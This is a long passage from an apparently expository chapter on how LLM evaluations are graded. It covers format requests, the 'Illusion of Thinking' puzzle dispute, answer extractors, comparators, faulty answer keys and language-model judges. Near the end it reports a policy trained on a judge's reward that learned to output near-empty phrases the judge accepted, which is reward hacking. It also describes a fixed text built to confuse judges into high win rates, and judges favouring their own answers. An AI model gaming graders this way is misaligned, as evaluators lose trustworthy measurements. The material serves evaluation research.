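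Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they disagree. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats including JSON. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it from the request alone. About 71 percent of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most.

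Verma came to the opposite conclusion with three models on 200 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Free answer (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Here the request helped two of the models, and most of the damage came from enforcement on one. (Verma's first attempt gave Qwen3-8B only 27.2 percent on free answers. Thinking mode was on, and the cap had cut the answers off.)

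Different choices of model explain only part of the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on the competition problems, while in Verma's runs the request raised its score by 4.2 points. The competition problems are harder, so shorter working may lower scores more on them, but neither study tested that explanation. The effect seems to depend on the combination of model, task and format, so an average from someone else's study is a poor predictor of it.

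The effect of the format also depends on the model's age and training. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues requested a format, and sometimes gained. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with remarks about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation.

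The grader can exaggerate the loss from requiring a particular format. Lee and colleagues found that pattern matching missed correct mathematical answers inside markup, so they switched to a judge, which reduced the measured loss. Their best remedy was to let the model answer freely and then have it rewrite the answer in the required format. This helped significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and hurt in two. On the science questions, however, two models scored 7 and 8 points higher after rewriting than with their free answers. Reformatting alone can't make more answers correct, so either the extractor had missed some of the free answers or the models kept working on the problems while rewriting. An evaluator who uses this method should find out which.

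Sometimes the choice of notation matters even after training. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, trained small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured ones, using six notations for the same content. One model got 87.5 percent of orders exactly right in ordinary words and 81.6 percent in JSON. A terse symbolic notation gave outputs about as short as those in words but reached only 79.7 percent, so brevity doesn't explain why words did better.

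Enforcing the format does prevent parse failures. In Verma's test of calls to software tools, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid outputs from 84.5 to 100 percent, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. If the claim is about mathematics or science, a free answer with a marked last line seems safer. If the model's output has to feed another program, the evaluator should measure free, requested and enforced answers on that model, since only requested and enforced answers resemble its use.

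### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a disagreement about answer formats became a public argument about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

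To free the largest disk, the player must first move the *N* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. Moving the largest disk takes one more move, and the *N* − 1 others then have to go back on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the smallest number of moves,

*M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, which gives *M*(*N*) = 2ᴺ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

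The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, each written as three numbers. A program replayed the list and gave credit only if every move was legal and the stack ended up in the right place. The solution didn't have to be the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. At around eight disks, the models' scores began to collapse toward zero, and the models began to write less reasoning. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

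Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, was impossible to solve at some of the sizes tested. In this puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. A solution exists only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The paper had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, and in those cases no output could have earned the point. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) and *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) soon pointed this out.

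Lawsen also calculated how many tokens the Hanoi lists need. At about 10 per move, twelve disks take 40,950 and thirteen take 81,910. The models had at most 64,000, so the largest puzzles in the first version of the paper couldn't fit. But an eight-disk list needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He argued that the models were choosing to stop. Chan saw something similar when he reran the test. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the list would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through it.

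Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributed the collapse to the experimental set-up and called it an "agentic gap".

Lawsen wrote his comment largely with Claude Opus, a language model, and according to the news site The Decoder, he later called it a joke filled with errors. Marcus dismissed the rebuttal for this reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. It is a good reason to check each argument separately, but the boat result is a theorem, so its truth doesn't depend on who repeated it.

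The Apple researchers revised their paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and defended the rest. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model reached any limit. This is strong evidence against truncation but weaker evidence against Chan's explanation, because a model that has stopped working carefully will also make mistakes early. The researchers also noted that the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

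Later experiments gave the models more room to write or asked them to write less. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) found the same collapse by eight disks, even though no outputs were truncated. The researchers then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time while software kept track of the disks. The models did worse and often looped, though the researchers ran each test only once.

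*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and ran each puzzle size ten times. Gemini still began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so the length of the move list can't be the whole explanation. The River Crossing results favoured the critics. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it easily handled the small puzzles that the Apple paper's models had failed. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

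A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each Hanoi move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes five disks 73 percent of the time, eight disks 8 percent of the time, and ten disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It shuffled the labels of ten disks, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and asked for only the first part of the move list. As that part grew longer, accuracy collapsed along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed even when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model can still make errors in its calculations.

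The Apple result still supports a claim, but a narrower one than its title makes. Several models from 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even with room to do so. The critics established that some test items were impossible and that a model may know the method even if it gets the list of moves wrong. Neither side's evidence settles whether the models could reason in general.

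Accepting Lawsen's program instead of the list of moves also changes what the test measures. Whoever runs the program carries out all 32,767 moves, so the grader does the work that the Apple test was meant to measure in the model. Writing the program is still an achievement, but a different one, and a model may have memorized the standard program. An evaluator should accept the program when testing whether a model understands the method, but needs the moves when testing whether it can carry out a long procedure without mistakes.

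Software around the model can make such slips rare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses a separate model call for each step of a task, discards suspicious replies, and accepts a move once it is a set number of votes ahead. The system completed a task of more than a million steps, about as many as twenty disks require, without a mistake. That result reflects both the model and the software around it, whereas the Apple test gave each model the whole puzzle at once.

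## Extracting an answer and comparing it with the key

Verma stored Qwen3-8B's outputs on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and graded them with three extractors. The scores were 90.37, 87.87 and 54.59 percent.

Extractors range from strict to tolerant, and five kinds are common.

| Extractor | How it finds the answer | What it misses | What it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | Reads what follows a set string | Right answers without the marker | Very little |
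| Last number | Takes the last number in the text | Answers with a remark after them | A closing number that matches the key by chance |
| Pattern list | Tries several phrasings in turn | Phrasings that nobody listed | Intermediate results that fit a pattern |
| Trained extractor | A language model picks out the answer | Some answers in long working | Answers that the output never gave |
| Restatement | The tested model reads its own output and answers again | Answers that change in the restating | Answers that the model reaches only in the restating |

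### One set of outputs, three scores

Verma's strictest extractor accepts a number only after four hash signs, the marker in GSM8K's own solutions. It found 1,159 right answers, or 87.87 percent.

Taking the last number instead gave 1,192 right answers, 33 more. Some outputs continued after the marker or gave their final value later, so at least part of the gain came from correct answers that had been missed. Some may also be false credit, because the last-number rule accepts any final number that matches the key, even if the output never reaches a conclusion. Verma warns against treating the higher score as proof that the last-number rule is better in general.

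The third extractor looked for phrases such as "answer is" and "final answer", or for an equation at the end of a passage, and took the last number if it found none of these. It credited only 720 outputs, because the patterns often matched a step in the middle of the working. In the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, a line such as "68 + 82 + 50 = 200" could make a rule of this kind return 200. Each pattern was meant to make the extractor more tolerant, but it also added a way to pick the wrong number. Taking the last number every time scores 90.37 percent, so the patterns lost a net 472 right answers.

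In Verma's experiment with output limits, the same model scored 92.04 percent at the same cap of 512 tokens, higher than any of these three scores. Verma calls the scoring "strict" in both places, but either the outputs or the rule must have differed, so the rule's name isn't enough to reproduce a score.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, found even larger differences among reasoning models. These are some of their GSM8K scores, in percent, for a large model from Alibaba and two smaller ones from DeepSeek:

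| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library's strict rule | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Library's flexible rule | 33.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| List of answer phrases | 89.6 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Model restates its answer | 95.0 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

The third row uses a different prompt, so it doesn't test extraction alone. Even without that row, the choice of rule changes which model looks best. R1-Qwen3-8B leads the much larger Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the flexible rule, but trails it by 4 points when the models restate their answers.

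Multiple-choice tests produce extraction errors of their own. In one output that Jo and colleagues examined, a rule that takes the last single capital letter as the answer returned C, a unit of measurement in the text of an option. Phrase lists can fail on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, because a model will usually call several options correct before identifying the one that isn't.

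### Extractors that are language models

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured how often an extractor picks the answer that a person would. They gave 50 multiple-choice questions to five small open models under four prompts, which produced 1,000 outputs. Four people read the outputs and recorded the answer they understood each output to give, without seeing the key or the model's name. They could also mark an output as having no valid answer, and did so 58 times.

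The researchers compared these readings with those of two kinds of extractor. One was a list of 18 patterns tuned on sample outputs, and the other was xFinder, a language model trained to pick out answers. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect.

| Prompt | 18 patterns | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about form | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
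| Reasoning, then a marked answer | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.970 |
| Marked answer only | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Five solved examples | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

When the answer is short and marked, a few text-matching patterns extract it as well as a trained model does. Both extractors do worst on outputs from the reasoning prompt, and most evaluators now ask for reasoning. Half of the outputs without a valid answer (29 of 58) came from that prompt, and an extractor that always returns an answer will get those wrong.

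These errors can distort findings about the models. On a larger set of questions, reasoning lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 6.3 points when answers were extracted with the pattern list, but by only 2.4 points when they were extracted with xFinder. More than half of the apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from outputs whose answers the patterns couldn't extract.

xFinder's main weakness was that it found answers where people found none. A model might argue that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then write "Answer: B. Africa". The researchers had another language model produce many such outputs by swapping the final answer, and xFinder flagged only 1.3 percent of them as invalid. This matters less than it seems to, because an invalid answer and a wrong answer both score 0. The extractor gives false credit only if the answer it returns happens to match the key. That is more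 likely when an output argues for several options at once, and xFinder flagged at most 3.3 percent of those.

### An output that lists every option

Suppose a model answers every four-option question with "The correct option is A, B, C or D". A grader that accepts any output containing the right option gives it 100 percent. An extractor that takes the first option letter always returns A, so the model scores about 25 percent if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. An extractor that requires exactly one option returns a parse failure every time, so the model scores 0.

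Molfese and colleagues ran a similar test on xFinder. Each text said it would give the correct option but then listed all the choices, so the right response was always "no valid answer". The 500-million-parameter version of xFinder named an option 96.9 percent of the time and was correct in 23.1 percent of those cases, about what guessing would give. The 8-billion-parameter version named an option only 15.3 percent of the time but was correct in 74.8 percent of those cases, so it had evidently worked out the answers itself.

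The larger version of xFinder did worse with a different wording, which listed the choices and included a remark that one of them was correct and easy to identify. It named an option in 58.9 percent of cases and was right in 68.2 percent of these, so outputs that contain no answer would score about 40 percent.

Checking that the extracted text appears in the output catches many invented answers, but it would not help here because the output contains every option. Few models would write such a list, though a truncated output can be just as uninformative. Molfese and colleagues first suspected the problem when xFinder returned answers for outputs that had stopped before giving one.

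### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues call their method answer regeneration. They give the tested model the question and its earlier output, add "Answer:", and turn off its reasoning mode. For a multiple-choice question, they can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For a mathematics problem, the reply is usually short enough for a simple rule to extract the answer.

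Qwen3-32B scored 87.1 percent on MMLU with regeneration and 82.1 percent with the best extraction rule. Regeneration raised the other four models' scores by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The researchers read 300 outputs on which regeneration and the rules disagreed, and regeneration matched their reading far more often. But on GSM8K, neither method was correct in most of the cases where the two disagreed. Regeneration was correct in 16.3 percent of them and the rule in 6.1 percent.

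Jo and colleagues support the method by noting that it ranks the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the rules did not. This is weak evidence, because if evaluators prefer whichever extractor gives the expected ranking, they will never find a case where the expectation is wrong.

The more serious worry is that the model keeps working on the problem while restating its answer. As a check, the paper also reports results with other models restating the answers. Llama-3.2-1B read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and scored 86.5 percent. In Molfese and colleagues' tests, this small model stayed below 50 percent on a corrected selection of MMLU questions, so most of the answers must already have been in Qwen3-32B's reasoning.

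A strong model that extracts another model's answer may add knowledge of its own. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8 percent when it restated its own answers and 72.5 percent when Qwen3-8B restated them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps, which keeps another model's knowledge out of the score. Even then, regeneration makes the model choose an answer for unfinished outputs, and between 2.8 and 6.8 percent of outputs had reached no conclusion within 4,096 tokens. An evaluator who wants to count these answers should describe the extra call as part of the test.

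### Missed credit in other fields and languages

A parsing error can reduce a model's measured accuracy to zero. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained a small language model to read entries from security logs and state the type of attack and its severity. Their strict parser looked for a field called `THREAT_TYPE`, ignoring case, but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore. The parser therefore read none of the attack types in 50 test entries and reported an accuracy of 0 percent. A tolerant parser gave 76 percent on the same outputs.

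Severity accuracy was 58 percent under both parsers, because both matched the field name "Severity". This is good evidence that the model was working and that a mismatched field name caused the zero. It doesn't show that 76 percent is the right figure, because the tolerant parser also merges detailed labels into broad categories, so that "SQL injection - union" counts as SQL injection, and Garware and Zisad did not measure how often it accepts a wrong label.

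The strict parser gave no error message when it couldn't read an answer, so unread answers looked the same as wrong ones. Garware and Zisad propose that whenever accuracy in a category is below 50 percent, evaluators report separate counts of wrong answers, empty outputs and answers the parser couldn't read.

Language can have a similar effect. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied 250 GSM8K problems that earlier researchers had translated into ten languages. A widely used extractor for this test deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, but French and German writers often use a comma for decimals and a full stop to separate thousands. The extractor therefore reads `2.000` (two thousand) as 2 and `616,00` (616) as 61600.

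The test also contained mistranslated and ambiguous questions, which Peter and colleagues corrected. GPT-5's scores on the French problems, in percent, separate the two effects:

| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original extractor | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Improved extractor | 90.0 | 98.4 |

With the improved extractor, GPT-5's deficit in French compared with English fell from 17.6 points to 1.2. A reader relying on the original scores would have concluded that the model reasons much worse in French. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 in French also shrank, from 8.4 points to 1.2 on the same questions.

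In Bengali, models sometimes wrote ৬১৬ instead of 616. Converting the numerals and fixing other extraction errors raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 45.2 to 86.4 percent. The improved extractor takes the last number in the output and drops two zeros after a comma or full stop. This works because every answer in the test is a whole number, and Peter and colleagues say that other tests would need a different rule.

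Korean attaches particles to the ends of words, so a program that compares whole words treats 서울은 (Seoul with a topic particle) as different from 서울. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) identifies these particles as the cause of some failures in processing Korean answers. Other Korean failures come from `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that puts a frame around an answer. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reads only the first box after the model's reasoning and counts the answer as wrong if it finds no readable box, even when the correct value appears in plain text. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, one model seemed to fail on nearly all its Korean responses because its answers were boxed. With better extraction, parse failures fell below 15 percent for every model, and the researchers think the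 remaining ones are unlikely to explain the changes in ranking they report.

Large models have parse failures too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked them to end every output with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics, the extractor failed on more than 60 percent of Llama-3 70B's outputs and about 20 percent of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, the medium and large models often had almost no failures.

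The share of outputs that fail to parse can exceed the share of missed credit, because some of those outputs are also wrong. Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points in mathematics to unreadable outputs, less than half its parse failure rate, so most of those outputs were wrong.

### Deciding whether two answers are equal

A correctly extracted answer can still lose its point at the comparator. On questions about a passage, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' extractor read every output from Gemma-3 27B, but the measured score was 28.7 points too low. The comparator was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the key share. In its usual form, the score combines precision *P*, the shared fraction of the answer, with recall *R*, the shared fraction of the key:

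*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the key is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", one of the answer's nine words matches the key. That gives *P* = 1/9, *R* = 1 and *F* = 0.2. The study's default pass mark is 0.5, so the correct answer fails because it is a full sentence.

Numbers need a tolerance for rounding. A fixed one, such as 0.01, suits dollars and cents. But if the key is a physical rate of 3 × 10⁻²⁰, a fixed tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0 as a right answer. A relative tolerance accepts an answer *a* for a key *k* when

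|*a* − *k*| ≤ *ε* |*k*|

With *ε* = 0.01 this works for the rate, but in the milk problem it accepts $610 when the correct answer is $616. Whole-number answers are safer with no tolerance.

Formulas are harder, because the same quantity can take many forms. A symbolic checker such as SymPy, a free algebra program, can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, which works for 1/√2 and √2/2. No checker can do this for every pair of formulas, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can always determine whether an expression built from ordinary arithmetic, sines, exponentials and absolute values equals zero everywhere. Checkers also fail because of differences in notation. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify, a comparator made for mathematical answers, Gemma-3 27B still lost 9.7 points to failed matches.

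*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) grades answers with a comparator followed by a judge. The comparator removes commas, converts the answer to a decimal number if possible, evaluates other expressions with SymPy, and accepts approximate equality. The judge then reviews only the answers that failed, which reduces missed credit but leaves any false credit from the earlier steps in place.

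The choice of judge matters even for this narrow task. Jo and colleagues had five models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to general-knowledge questions against the key. Three gave it between 47 and 50 percent. Qwen3-32B, judging its own answers, gave 3.1 percent, and R1-Llama-8B gave 93.9 percent. People checked 100 verdicts from each of these two judges and found that Qwen3-32B had marked nearly every answer incorrect, while R1-Llama-8B had marked nearly every answer correct.

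Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a small classifier (210 million parameters) to decide whether an answer matches the key. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it agreed with their reference labels 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for pattern matching with Math-Verify. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the same language model labelled both its training data and the test data. But people agreed with those labels in 97.5 percent of 3,212 checks, so most of the advantage is probably real.

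Evaluators can also write questions whose answers are easy to compare with the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which had formulas as answers. To avoid relying on a judge, it supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers. Equivalent formulas give the same number, and a wrong formula is very unlikely to match by luck. It also supplied values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list didn't reveal which ones mattered.

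This reduces coverage somewhat. One problem requires the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light in a solid, for both fast and slow axions. The numerical version requires only the rate for slow axions, so a mistake in the formula for fast ones doesn't affect the score.

The numbers also depend on conventions that a formula would have shown. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two prompts did not specify a convention, so they changed the grader to accept each choice the models had made. They disclosed the change, and it was fairer than marking valid answers wrong. But a later system could still lose the point by making a different valid choice, so it would have been better to derive the permitted answers from the question.

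### When the key is wrong

A grader that strips units and compares numbers can reject a correct answer when the question doesn't say which unit to use. One GSM8K problem asks how long Billy needs to prepare 60 potatoes if each takes a minute and a half to peel and 5 seconds to cut. The answer is 5,700 seconds, or 95 minutes, and the grader will accept only one of those numbers. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English questions to remove problems of this kind.

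In another problem, Adrien earned $40,000 four years ago, 30 percent more than Lylah. Both salaries have since risen by 40 percent, and the task is to find their total now. Lylah earned 40,000 / 1.3, or about $30,769, so the total is about $99,077. The key is 95,200 because its writer took Lylah's salary to be 30 percent lower than Adrien's, or $28,000. A model therefore gets no point for the correct answer but gets one for making the same mistake as the writer.

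Errors like these matter more as models improve. GPT-5 missed six of the 250 English problems in their original form and one after the corrections.

GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they took these answers to the specialists who had contributed the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answers every time. For problems this hard, a disagreement between the key and a strong model is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong.

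Both groups found faulty keys by looking at questions that strong models seemed to fail. Correcting these keys can only raise those models' scores, because the search misses any question where the model and the key share a mistake. When the answer is a long decimal number, the two are unlikely to share a mistake by chance. They could still share one that came from a common source, and some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. An evaluator can look for shared mistakes by having someone rework a random sample of the questions on which the best models were marked correct.

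## Grading with rubrics and language-model judges

Evaluators use judges to grade proofs, essays and advice to patients, and also short answers that fail an automatic comparison with the reference answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a public website. Text comparison accepted only 45 to 60 percent of the answers that earned a point. A judge accepted the rest, so about half of each model's score depended on the judge.

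A judge is the hardest part of a grader to restrict. It may fill in working that the output left out or guess at what the model meant. If a model gives Mrs. Lim's earnings as $661 instead of $616, a judge might treat the swapped digits as a typing slip, and the score would then include the judge's guess. Sharma and colleagues told their judge not to solve the puzzles and to reject answers that hedged between several options, but a judge may not follow such instructions.

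### What to show a judge and what to ask for

Without an answer key, a judge must be able to recognize a correct answer itself, rather than only check whether an answer means the same thing as the key. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges graded other models' answers more accurately on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. On a set labeled by human preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels 85 percent of the time and the older GPT-4o 83 percent. On a set labeled by which answer was objectively correct, Gemini matched 96 percent of the time and GPT-4o 67 percent, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Checking the two judges only against human preferences would have made them look nearly equal.

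Scores also depend on the quality of the answer key. Sharma and colleagues first graded against a fragment of each puzzle's accepted answer, then switched to complete answers. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 68.9 to 66.1 percent, because the judge had been accepting partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Switching between three strong judges changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also found that what a judge was shown mattered more than which judge was used, although the most expensive of its three judges cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

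An evaluator can ask for a score on a scale, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no on each item of a rubric. Scores are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges without an answer key and found that their scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Scores are also hard to turn into verdicts. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to give scores from 1 to 10 and counted any score above 5 as correct. Its verdicts agreed with the reference labels on only 26.7 percent of GSM8K answers, while Qwen-3 14B, which only had to reply true or false, agreed on 99 percent.

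Choosing between two answers forces the judge to distinguish them, but their order can influence the choice. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, one position won about 69 percent of the time. This judge also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is right. A common remedy is to run both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. A comparison also shows only which answer the judge preferred, and both may be bad. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' standards changed from pair to pair, but much less when the judge wrote out its criteria first.

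Rubric items show where an answer lost points, and each requires only a narrow decision from the grader. But someone has to write them, and an answer can't earn credit for a good idea that nobody foresaw.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right about 96 to 97 percent of the time with either short or long instructions, though only 60 to 70 percent of the time on ambiguous items. With long instructions, judges gave undeserved credit less often (249 errors, down from about 330) but withheld deserved credit more often (226 errors, up from about 76). An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss this change.

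Some judges also give different verdicts when they grade the same item again. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one judge did so on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from its output.

### Points for empty answers

Judges can fail the removal test even when they are given the answer key. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training a model with a judge's verdicts as its reward. The model's outputs shrank to short opening phrases with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking these as correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, some just a single punctuation mark. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted these responses 66 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51 percent and GPT-4o 10 percent. OpenAI's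 o1 and Claude 4 averaged under 1 percent, but on harder open-ended questions o1 accepted one of the phrases 10.8 percent of the time.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help, and neither did taking a majority of several verdicts. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a great deal. One possible explanation is that the judges had been working on the question instead of comparing the output with the key. The researchers also retrained two judges on 160,000 graded examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. False credit for near-empty responses fell almost to zero, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90).

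In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed text as the answer to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with another model's. Texts that only asked for a high rating won less than 1 percent of the time. A text built to confuse the judge about which parts of its prompt were the answers had a win rate of 86.5 percent after the benchmark's adjustment for length, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified real model. The same approach scored 83.0 out of 100 on a second benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on a third.

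The researchers had tuned that text against a single judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a model actually attempting the task would not produce it. Zhao and colleagues' result is more worrying for ordinary evaluations because training led to exploitation of the weakness without anyone trying to cheat. Newer judges still have some of this weakness. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that judges tended not to give zero to coherent mathematics, even when it was irrelevant to the problem. They also gave points to outputs that contained only a formatted error message.

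### Length, style and family

Judges may also favour answers written by themselves or by related models. A high score for one's own answer isn't evidence of this, because the answer may be good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

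bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about the same without a rubric. On a smaller set of questions, telling the judges which model wrote each answer lowered the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names does not prevent it. The judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of evidence an answer used.

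This method can't show whose ranking was right, and physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a given test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. But 97 percent of all its verdicts were right, so such errors were rare. They may also come from the model repeating the faulty reasoning that produced the code, rather than from favouritism.

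Sharma and colleagues found almost no such preference in their three judges. Claude Opus 4.8 had favoured Claude models by 1.4 points with the fragmentary keys, but by only 0.3 with complete ones. A key gives the judge the answer, whereas a criterion such as "passes this test" leaves the judge to work out whether the code does. That would explain why a good key removes a preference that objective criteria don't.

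The preference also varies from judge to judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers even after controlling for answer quality, but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency toward models from the judge's own family. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was worst when judges compared two answers directly, and that a majority vote among judges from different families only partly reduced it.

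Evidence from 2026 seems to conflict on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Their analysis is more sensitive because it compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them. But longer medical answers may also be more complete, and neither study separated useful content from padding. An evaluator could do that by lengthening some answers without adding useful content and having the judge grade both versions.

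### Right answers that judges reject

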